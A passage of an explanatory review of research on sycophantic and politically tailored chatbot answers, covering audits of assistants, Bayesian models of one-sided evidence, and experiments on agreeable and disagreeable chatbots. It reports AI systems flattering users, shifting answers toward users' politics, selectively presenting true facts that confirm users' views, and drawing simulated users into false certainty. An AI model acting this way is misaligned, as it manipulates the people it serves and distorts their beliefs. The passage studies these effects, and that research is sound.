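Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit, since the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's language in each conversation from −1 to +1 by counting politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented worker" on the left and "illegal immigrant" on the right. When a user's score was one unit higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 units higher on average.

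This may not count as tailoring. The researchers also compared different conversations by the same person and found a stronger relationship (0.42). ChatGPT was evidently responding more to the wording of each conversation than to a settled picture of the user. It could repeat a user's phrase "illegal immigrant" and still give her the same evidence as everyone else.

### Students who rated their own answers

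Jain and colleagues, at MIT and Penn State, studied real users and had them judge the answers themselves. They had 38 students use a chatbot for everyday tasks for two weeks. The researchers then had models explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, including immigration, taxes and abortion. For each subject, students saw one explanation that drew on their chat history and one that didn't, in random order, and rated how closely each matched their political views, from 1 ("very dissimilar") to 4 ("very similar").

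On average, the chat history made no clear difference. It raised the rating by 0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and lowered it by 0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and either change could easily be due to chance. But these averages combine students whose politics the model described accurately with students whose politics it did not. The students had also rated how well each model could describe their politics. When a description was rated very accurate, the model's explanations matched the student's views more closely than when the model had declined to guess. The difference was about a quarter of a point for GPT 4.1 Mini and nearly half a point for Claude.

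Students gave the two explanations different ratings 48 percent of the time. Because each student saw only one explanation of each kind, this figure includes random variation as well as any tailoring, whereas the Princeton researchers subtracted such variation from their results. Ratings for GPT 4.1 Mini also had little room to rise, since its explanations without any history already averaged 3.22 out of 4.

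### Some assistants take no side at all

The company that makes an assistant can affect its answers more than anything the user reveals. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The scripted user mentioned a randomly assigned opinion during small talk, asked a question, pressed twice for a direct answer, and then asked the system to guess his ideology.

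On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered everyone and moved toward each user's view. Google's Gemma 4 took no position for anyone. Grok 4.3 moved toward conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position for 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. When it took a position, it didn't move toward the user's view.

Timoneda included a question with nothing at stake, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six systems sided with the user. So the ones that showed restraint on abortion were able to adapt their answers. On climate change and Nazism, where he treated the answer as settled, five of the six gave everyone the same firm reply.

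He counts an answer that sets out both sides without choosing one as a refusal. On a contested question, such an answer may be what a user needs, so a high refusal rate isn't a failing in itself. But it matters who gets refused, and an average can hide this. On a scale where 0 means that abortion should always be illegal and 10 means always legal, an assistant that answers 10 to liberals and 0 to conservatives averages 5, the same as one that gives everybody a balanced answer.

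### Why the estimates differ

| Audit | How the assistant learned the user's politics | What the auditors measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Memory of 160 real users' own chats | Slant of full answers | 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's side |
| Soares and colleagues | One sentence naming the user's side | Agreement or disagreement with short statements | All 21 models moved toward the user, and most changed sides |
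| Bisbee and colleagues | Arguments by simulated partisans | Whether the simulated user thought it had won | 60 to 90 percent of conversations |
| Jain and colleagues | Two weeks of 38 students' everyday chats | Students' ratings of policy explanations, from 1 to 4 | No clear average change, but up to half a point when the model knew their politics |
| Timoneda | An opinion mentioned in small talk | Whether the system took a position, and which | From siding with every user to siding with none |

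These results are in different units and can't be converted into one another. The audits also differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute the gap to any one difference, though some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

How much answers change seems to depend on how clear the evidence of the user's politics is, rather than on whether the user states them. Neither the simulated partisans nor Timoneda's scripted users named an ideology, yet some assistants changed their answers a lot for both. An opinion on abortion is fairly clear evidence even without a party label. The students' results fit this explanation, since a few weeks of coursework questions didn't reveal some students' politics, and the answers students received didn't change on average.

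Real users seldom make their politics as clear as the UNICAMP study did. In several hundred thousand WildChat conversations, Bisbee and colleagues found only 39 users who explicitly called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative. Assistants don't always save political opinions to memory, either. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give new ChatGPT accounts a political history. When they stated the same four opinions ten times, ChatGPT saved nothing. It saved a view on abortion only after eight messages discussing the topic, but then saved the same persona's opinion on gun control at once.

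When the opinions did reach ChatGPT, they affected its answers on other subjects. ChatGPT mentioned the economy and local matters more to the persona with Republican views, and democracy and global matters more to the one with Democratic views. This happened whether the opinions were in memory or in custom instructions. The researchers compared the answers mainly by reading them closely, so their study is better evidence that a user's political opinions affect answers on other subjects than of how large the effect is.

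The Princeton average of 0.10 standard deviations may therefore understate the shift for some participants, because ChatGPT may have had good information about some people's politics and almost none about others'. If it had that information for only one in five, and the answers to everyone else didn't change, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations for that fifth would produce the same average and would be a serious effect for those people. The true fraction could equally be much higher and the shift more evenly spread.

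*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* shows how an auditor could separate these possibilities. In its test, one memory names the user's party, and another gives only an occupation, such as college professor or real estate broker, which in the United States hints at a party. If both change the answer equally, a hint of the user's party is enough to produce the full effect. A third memory, that the user keeps a houseplant on the desk, serves as a placebo. It shouldn't affect a political answer, so any change it causes comes from having a memory at all.

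Placebos of this kind are worth including because a long conversation can change a model's answers even when it contains nothing about the user. When Jain and colleagues tested personal advice, they gave some models long conversations unrelated to the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 percentage points more likely to let the user off without any criticism.

Simulated users probably also inflate the estimates by arguing. The DeepSeek personas were told to change the assistant's position, which most people who ask about an election aren't trying to do. On the other hand, real users may have years of chat history, which no simulated user in these audits had, so the audits could miss its effect on answers.

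The length of the conversation matters little. Bisbee and colleagues measured how similar the chatbot's text was to the user's on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity rose by only 0.0016 with each turn, or 0.016 over ten turns, from a level mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. Timoneda cites other research in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question, so pressure may have an effect that length alone doesn't. Neither length nor pressure can explain the gap between the UNICAMP and Princeton results, because the UNICAMP models changed sides in a single turn.

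It may also matter that the UNICAMP researchers tested models through an *API*, a connection for software developers that bypasses the consumer app. ChatGPT's app adds OpenAI's instructions, memory and other tools, which is why the Princeton researchers say they audited people's accounts. OpenAI's instructions could well reduce the slant. But none of these audits tested the same users and questions through both an app and an API, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

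The form of the answer probably explains a good part of the gap. Suppose an assistant normally gives equal space to the evidence for and against a higher minimum wage, but shifts to 55 percent for and 45 against when it knows about the shelf stocker's job. A judge might barely notice the shift in a full answer, but it could decide the reply if the assistant has to choose "agree" or "disagree". The UNICAMP models could have chosen "neutral", but they seldom did.

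Google's Gemma 3 had one of the highest chameleon indexes when it rated statements, while Gemma 4 took no side on abortion with any user in an open-ended conversation. The comparison is imperfect because both the model versions and the questions differed, but it is a reason not to treat a high chameleon index as a forecast of what users will see.

The Princeton figure, which is small, is the best available estimate for an ordinary question to ChatGPT with memory on. It's a poor guide for a user who has told an assistant her politics and likes to argue with it, and the larger estimates may be more accurate for her. A model update can also make any of these estimates obsolete. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the older one accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the newer one accommodated only conservatives.

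## How one-sided evidence changes a reasonable person's beliefs

Suppose an assistant gives the shelf stocker and the shop owner different studies of the minimum wage, all of them real and accurately described. Even a reader who weighs every study correctly can end up badly wrong if she doesn't know how the assistant chose them.

### Four studies each

Whether a higher minimum wage would eliminate few jobs or many is a factual question. The stocker thinks "few" is 60 percent likely, and the owner thinks it is 40 percent likely. Suppose each study counts 2 to 1, meaning that it is twice as likely to find small losses if the true losses are small as if they are large, and vice versa.

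Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, is easiest to follow with odds. The stocker's 60 percent is odds of 3 to 2. Each study that finds small losses doubles the first number, so four take her to 48 to 2, or 96 percent. The owner starts at 2 to 3. Each study that finds large losses doubles the second number, so four take him to 2 to 48, or 4 percent. They began 20 points apart and are now 92 points apart. If each had received two studies of each kind, the doublings would have cancelled out and both probabilities would have stayed the same.

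(The calculation treats the studies as independent. Dube's paper and the one by Clemens and colleagues use the same government data, so real studies would often count for less than this.)

Both users do the arithmetic correctly, but they mistakenly treat four selected studies as a fair sample. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) discusses the Monty Hall problem, which has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Given that the host was never going to reveal the car, door 2 has it two times in three. A contestant who considers only the fact that the car isn't behind door 3 would think doors 1 and 2 equally likely. That fact is true, but what it implies depends on why the host revealed it.

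If the two users had received the same evidence, their beliefs might have moved closer together. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) describes classic results suggesting that this happens when people reason by Bayes's rule from the same information, though it finds exceptions when people learn about several issues at once. Tailoring makes this convergence less likely because each user learns from a different set of studies.

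### A source that draws on the user's own view

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, turn this idea into a general model. An unbiased source draws its evidence from the world as it is, whatever the user believes, while a sycophantic source draws it from the world as it would be if the user were right. In both cases, the user updates by Bayes's rule and assumes that the source is unbiased.

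When the source is unbiased, a reasonable person multiplies her belief in each hypothesis by how well it predicted each piece of evidence. After many pieces, she believes the hypothesis that predicts best more than the others. If the truth is among the hypotheses she is considering, her belief in it approaches 100 percent.

For the sycophantic source, write b(h) for her current belief in a hypothesis h. She tells the source some hypothesis g, and the model assumes that she picks it at random in proportion to her beliefs, so she names g with probability b(g). The source then produces evidence d with probability p(d | g), the chance of seeing d if g were true. Adding up over everything she might have named, the chance that she receives d is:

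chance of d = sum over g of p(d | g) × b(g)

When d arrives, she applies Bayes's rule:

new b(h) = p(d | h) × b(h) / [sum over g of p(d | g) × b(g)]

The denominator of this fraction is the probability of d. Her average new belief is the sum, over every possible d, of her new belief after seeing d times the probability of d. Multiplying by that probability cancels the denominator, which leaves the sum of p(d | h) × b(h) over every possible d. The probabilities p(d | h) add up to 1, so her average new belief is b(h), the same as her original belief.

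The same is true of the stocker. She names "few" 60 percent of the time, and evidence drawn from a hypothesis supports it two times in three, so she has a 53 percent chance of receiving a study that finds small losses. That study would raise her from 60 percent to 75 percent. Otherwise she receives a study that finds large losses, which would lower her to 43 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 60 percent, which is where she started.

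The average doesn't show how each person's beliefs change. If 1,000 people start at 60 percent and continue like this for long enough, about 600 will become nearly certain that the losses are small, and about 400 will become nearly certain that they are large. The split would be the same whichever answer was true. An unbiased source would eventually have led nearly all of them to the right answer.

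Real people probably don't name hypotheses at random. If the stocker always stated the view she found more likely, her average belief after one study would rise from 60 percent to about 64, again whether or not she was right. The assistant in the four-study example is even more one-sided, because it never shows a contrary study.

### The hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the model on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1.

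Someone who guesses that the rule is "numbers that go up by 2" learns nothing from testing 8-10-12, because it fits both her guess and the real rule, but the result feels like confirmation. Testing 2-8-14 would have shown her that she was wrong.

| Sequences the chatbot offered | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
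| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the chatbot chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with a chatbot given ordinary instructions as with one that the researchers had told to confirm their guesses. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers.

The confidence results support the model better than the discovery results do. The difference between 8.4 and 14.1 percent could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that contradicting people helps them find the rule. More people dropped out of the random group, where about a sixth gave no final confidence rating. Counting a sixth of that group as failures would still leave a discovery rate of about 25 percent, roughly four times the default chatbot's.

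People don't usually have strong feelings about even numbers, though, and the study took most participants about five minutes. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker in politics, where beliefs are harder to shift, or stronger, because companies train models heavily to avoid giving offense.

### What suspicion is worth

The users in this model are careful but naive. Suppose the stocker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant picks only studies that agree with her. If it does, she will see four such studies whether losses are small or large. If it doesn't, her chance of seeing four in a row is about 20 percent when losses are small and about 1 percent when they are large.

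When we average the two possibilities, four agreeable studies are 60 percent likely if losses are small and 51 percent likely if they are large. Together, the studies now favor small losses by about 1.2 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, so her confidence that losses are small rises from 60 percent to only about 64. She also becomes 89 percent sure that the assistant picked the studies. If she had started with just a 10 percent suspicion that it had, her confidence in small losses would still have risen only to 79 percent.

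With the same 50 percent suspicion, two supporting studies would have raised her confidence to 66 percent, slightly higher than four did. A long run of supporting studies looks more like selection than luck, so a mildly slanted answer can persuade a suspicious reader more than a blatantly slanted one.

But if the assistant was honest and the four studies were a fair sample, she should have gone to 96 percent, and her suspicion kept her from learning something true.

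### Spirals

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how a user's suspicion of a chatbot affects their beliefs over a long conversation. They wanted to explain why some people became convinced of something outlandish after weeks of talking to a chatbot. One accountant came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

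In the simulation, a user starts out considering both answers to a yes-or-no question equally likely, then talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whichever best supports what the user just said. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations at each setting, and counted how many users ever became 99 percent sure of the wrong answer.

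When the chatbot could make things up and always flattered the user, half of the users became certain of something false. The version more relevant to political tailoring was limited to true facts. It led fewer users to false certainty, but still more than an impartial chatbot did, even when it flattered the user in only one round out of ten.

True facts can do this in the simulation because the chatbot chooses which of two facts to share. Only 40 percent of all facts support the wrong view, but when a user voices that view, a chatbot that always flatters has at least one supporting fact to share 64 percent of the time. When she voices the right view, she hears a misleading fact only 16 percent of the time. Hearing misleading facts early on can be enough to make her more than about 71 percent sure of the wrong answer. Beyond that point, she voices it so often that most of the facts she hears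 support it.

Chandra and colleagues then made the user suspicious. She knew the chatbot might be flattering her and exactly how it would do so, but had to work out how often. Far fewer users reached false certainty, but some still did. When the chatbot could invent facts, the risk was greatest at moderate levels of flattery and fell at high ones, because the user caught on. When it could only select among true facts, the risk kept rising with the amount of flattery. The researchers think selection leaves the user less evidence of the flattery.

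These simulations show that people can become certain of something false without being stupid or engaging in wishful thinking. We can't use them to estimate how common this is, because the simulated users have no other source of information and spend 100 rounds on one question, while hardly anyone spends that long on the minimum wage.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, models people who receive mostly one-sided evidence and finds that those who understand how the source filters it aren't misled. Experiments suggest, however, that many people don't use this knowledge even when they have it.

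In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had participants at the University of Bonn estimate the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only when necessary to reach a minimum of three. Enke told participants how this worked and quizzed them on it before they began.

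In one round, participants who guessed "above" could see 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. They could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100, so probably about 70 each, which makes the best estimate 110. The median answer was 120. In a comparison group that saw stand-ins for the hidden numbers, it was 110. Over all the rounds, answers were on average roughly halfway between the right answer and the one that ignores the hidden numbers. This average combines people who corrected fully with people who didn't correct at all. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, but an on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half.

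Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, found much the same thing with arguments instead of numbers. Students read the background to real legal disputes, then arguments for one side or both, which added no new facts. They predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would favor the plaintiff. Those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 on average, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The researchers had repeatedly reminded both groups that they had only half of the case.

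Students who had read one side were also more confident than those who had read both, but no more accurate. The bias was largest when the two sides were about equally persuasive, as they are on many contested questions. In a later experiment, some students rated how strong the missing side's arguments would probably be before making their prediction. This reduced the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7.

If the stocker is like these participants, a warning that her answers may be tailored will help less than the calculation suggests, and a prompt to consider what the other side would say may help more. Brundage, Little and You (2024) reviewed the research in *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs* and found strong laboratory evidence that people fail to correct for biased samples, but few if any direct tests outside the laboratory. In actual politics, someone who grows fonder of a party after watching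 a partisan channel may have ignored the channel's bias, or may have allowed for it but underestimated it.

### Answers that include both sides

Real answers are seldom as one-sided as the stocker's four studies, and the difference can reverse the result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. These included how much money to send to a stranger and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, and for some decisions they then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing.

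The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning. Yet the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. This also happened with the moral decisions and those with no correct answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the opposite. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more supportive, so that 77 percent of its considerations agreed with the user, the conversations no longer brought people closer together, but people didn't move further apart than they would have without a chatbot.

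This is probably because people had already thought of the reasons for their own leaning and had neglected the reasons against it. Suppose an assistant gives the stocker five points in favor of "few" and three against, and each point in favor doubles the odds while each point against halves them. If all eight are new to her, she goes from 60 percent to 86. If she already knew three of the five favorable points, they shouldn't move her again. Only two points for and three against are new, so she drops to 43 percent. A slanted answer can therefore correct a user whose own knowledge is more slanted than the answer.

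This is good evidence that slant doesn't always make people more extreme. It may not fully apply to partisan questions, because participants were new to these decisions, while someone who has argued about the minimum wage for years has probably heard most of the opposing points. The benefit also depends on the assistant including opposing points.

People may not follow Bayes's rule closely either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 Americans revised their beliefs after seeing AI recommendations. A recommendation that agreed with a confident person barely changed her belief, roughly as the rule implies, since she had little room to become surer. But recommendations changed people's beliefs at least as much when they strongly contradicted an existing belief, though the rule implies that a confident person's belief should hardly change. If political beliefs work the same way, a single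 opposing study could undo more than the calculations here suggest.

Most users will eventually come across such a study through friends, newspapers or opponents. If a friend sends the stocker two studies that found large losses, her confidence falls from 96 percent to 86. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds outside sources to a model of the spiral, in which a person's opinion can settle into either a delusional state or an accurate one. Reliable outside evidence can move the opinion from the delusional state to the accurate one, but only if the person trusts the source, so it would have little effect in one of Nguyen's echo chambers.

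### When there is no hidden rule

Unlike the number puzzle, the question of how many lost jobs a given raise is worth may have no right answer. If it has none, Batista and Griffiths's result that users get no closer to the truth doesn't clearly apply to that part of the dispute.

A user can still be wrong about a question of value. She may be certain only because she has never heard a good objection. She may not know the best reasons on the other side, such as that raising the minimum wage could deprive the least experienced workers of their first job, and so may not realize what she would have to give up under her own position. She may even hold a view that, by her own standards, she would abandon if she heard those reasons.

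Brenner and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to measure some of this. They asked students to predict how people who had heard both sides would vote, which has a right answer, and didn't score them on which party deserved to win the lawsuit, which may be a matter of judgement. A researcher could similarly ask the stocker to predict how people who had read the best case for and against a $17 minimum wage would judge it. If she has seen only one side, she will probably overestimate how much they would agree with her, even if hearing the other side wouldn't have changed her mind.

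## Experiments with chatbots that agree or disagree

Conlon and Schwardmann's mildly flattering chatbot brought people closer together, but it mostly discussed decisions that were new to them. People usually already have an opinion on gun control or abortion. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 Americans discuss such subjects with chatbots that took their side or challenged them.

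### Agreement on gun control and abortion

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 people rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's view and another to question it. A third version had no special instructions, and a control version talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

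The agreeable chatbot made people more certain and more extreme, meaning their ratings moved toward the ends of the scale. The disagreeable chatbot did the reverse, and both effects were small. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that agreement raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while disagreement lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control chat. Conlon and Schwardmann more cautiously write that chatbots told to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

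The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly change how extreme participants' views were, although the researchers had predicted that it would. This result is reassuring because that version is the closest to what most people use. But the chatbot knew only what participants typed during the chat, and an assistant with memory may know much more.

In the last experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The researchers separated validation from supportive facts, which agreeable answers usually combine. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others validated the view or disagreed with it without giving facts. People ended up more extreme after supportive facts than after opposing ones, but when the chatbot gave no facts, whether it agreed made no difference to how extreme their views were. Validation mainly affected how much people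 enjoyed the chat, and largely explained why they liked the agreeable chatbot. The facts were what changed their opinions, as the Bayesian account of one-sided evidence would predict.

This comparison sets supportive facts against opposing ones, so it can't show which had the larger effect. Other research suggests the opposing facts may have. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence that any of them increased it. The likely reason, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, is that people already know the arguments for their own side.

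Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, also found that people held less extreme views after a chatbot argued against them than people who had chatted about something nonpolitical. Their two experiments included 1,035 Americans in total, and the chatbot argued about the subject on which each participant was most polarized, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. When the chatbot also accepted that other positions were reasonable and asked questions, participants felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them and more readily recognized the limits of their own knowledge. A firm, direct chatbot was less effective at this.

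Chatbots that campaign for a candidate have effects about as large as those Rathje and colleagues found. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments in which a roughly six-minute conversation moved American voters nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The chatbots were particularly good at weakening opposition among voters who supported the other candidate.

### Advice about people's own conflicts

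Agreement seems to have a much larger effect when people ask about their own behavior. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. The researchers took their material from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave 11 AI models posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

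In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written such a post and read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference agreeable advice made on a seven-point scale, compared with advice that didn't take the person's side.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
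|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship included apologizing, taking the initiative to improve matters and changing one's own behavior. The effects were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels, but a whole point on a seven-point scale is a lot for one conversation. The agreeable chatbot was also realistic, in that it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

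Neither the tone of the reply nor the label changed the results significantly. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding that validation without facts didn't move opinions, and it suggests that making a sycophantic assistant sound less warm wouldn't help much. What the advice left out may matter more. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view. This analysis was exploratory, but an answer on the minimum wage that left out the shop owner's payroll would have a similar gap.

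These results don't apply directly to politics, because a crowd had agreed that the person in each imagined conflict was wrong, and contested questions have no such consensus. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that the experiments had no group without AI advice. If critical advice made people more apologetic than they would have been with no advice, part of the gap is a benefit of criticism rather than a harm of flattery.

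The experiments may also understate what happens over time, because each covered one brief interaction. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who wasn't involved, says sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people become easier to talk to after a chatbot agrees with them. Participants talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or gave both sides, and then had a discussion with another person. The rate of agreeable expressions in that discussion was 49 percent after the reinforcing chatbot, 39 percent after the balanced one and 31 percent after the opposing one. Disagreeable expressions were about equally common in all three groups.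 The two studies don't contradict each other, because being pleasant to a stranger is easier than apologizing to a friend.

### Whether people notice, and whether they want more

Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. They saw the agreeable ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the agreeable model more, rated its replies about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), they found both kinds of advice equally neutral, even though the agreeable model was less objective.

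In the experiment that varied the label, agreeable advice had a larger effect on people who mistakenly thought the adviser was objective. They became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends.

But people can recognize sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), about 290 people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy after personal or moral conversations. The ratings differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. The questions covered uncritical agreement and obsequiousness rather than bias, which probably explains much of the contrast. The stocker could notice that an assistant always agrees with her about wages and still consider it unbiased, because she thinks she is right.

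In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments about as likable and convincing as a neutral one. The researchers conclude from these ratings that participants were unaware of the influence. That may be true, but a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade her and still give it an average rating.

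Chatbots can also agree more than people like. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary chatbot, which was already somewhat sycophantic, with one they had told to be more so. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

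The other two teams compared agreement with a challenge or a refusal to take the person's side, so their results show that people dislike being opposed, not that they want as much agreement as possible. If people prefer a moderate amount, a company that follows its users' preferences has little reason to make its assistant more flattering or to remove the flattery already there.

### Chatbots that speak for a party

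Assistants usually present themselves as nonpartisan, but researchers can give a chatbot a party. This lets them separate the effect of a speaker's party from the effect of what the speaker says, which is hard to do with human partners. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to pick an issue and describe their position on it. Each participant then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

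The researchers used the own-party chatbot that agreed as the baseline, since people have that kind of political conversation most often. At the start, participants rated their own party an average of 47.5 points warmer than the other one. Compared with the baseline group, the final gap was 3.1 points smaller among those who talked with an own-party chatbot that disagreed, and 5.3 points smaller among those who talked with an other-party chatbot that agreed.

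The dissenter mostly made people cooler toward their own party, by 2.3 points, while the agreeable opponent made them 4.3 points warmer toward the other party. Both changes count as less affective polarization on the thermometer, but someone who wants Americans to get along better would presumably care more about the second. Participants were less satisfied with conversations that defied their expectations, which may make such chatbots hard to sell.

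An opponent who disagreed, as most people would expect an opponent to, also reduced the gap by 3.0 points. This effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They suggest that the chatbot's instructions to stay civil may have contributed.

None of the chatbots changed people's policy views, and the changes in feelings didn't last. When 1,627 participants returned at least four weeks later, the only remaining difference was that people who had talked with the dissenter thought their own party was further from their position than the baseline group did.

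The experiment used the agreeing own-party chatbot as the baseline, so it doesn't show whether that chatbot made people more polarized or the other chatbots made them less so. This is an important gap for the question of tailoring, because an assistant that silently takes the user's side most resembles the baseline chatbot.

The agreeable opponent also reduced the gap people perceived between the parties on their issue by 9.6 points. This could either improve or distort their perceptions. A chatbot posing as a Republican who wants a $15 minimum wage may make the stocker feel closer to Republicans. But the median Republican favors $11, so she would be wrong to conclude that the parties agree, although the gap is modest.

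In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 partisans spend ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy, after instructing it to answer as a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, participants' estimates of the other party's real attitudes were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they rated that party 4.3 points warmer.

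The improvement is a little surprising, because both chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented. The Republican chatbot scored 3.1 for environmental concern, while real Republicans averaged 3.7. Democrats had guessed even lower than 3.1, so the chatbot still moved their estimates closer to the real average. It could just as easily make a well-informed person's estimate less accurate.

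In a follow-up with 679 Democrats, those who talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 on the thermometer, while those who had discussed cats and dogs or played Space Invaders rated them at 17. In another experiment, 1,069 partisans chose between three minutes with a real opponent and three minutes contemplating their own death. Of those who had talked to the chatbot, 67 percent chose the opponent, compared with 61 percent of the control group.

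Most of the added warmth faded within a week. In a new sample of 1,104 Democrats, the effect shrank from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Combining this sample with the earlier one left a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) told 527 people to argue with an AI either for their own view or, as devil's advocates, against it. The AI always took the opposite side, so people who defended their own view heard the case against it, while the devil's advocates heard the AI defend what they already believed. Arguing for their own view reduced participants' affective polarization more, by 0.21 standard deviations, and moved their opinions further toward the other side. Participants thus benefited more in the short run from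 hearing opposing arguments than from coming up with them, so the experiment does not support chatbots that agree with users.

The devil's advocates did show a small rise in empathy over the following two weeks, although this comes from an exploratory analysis. People who argued for their own view against the AI were afterwards less supportive of democratic norms than people who wrote an essay defending their view without the AI. Only 58 participants wrote essays of either kind, so this evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that everything improves when hostility falls.

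Changing people's political opinions doesn't reliably improve their feelings toward opponents. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's views but had weaker and less consistent effects on *democratic reciprocity*, the regard that people extend to their political opponents. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found a change in feelings without a change in opinions.

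### Eight weeks of covert argument

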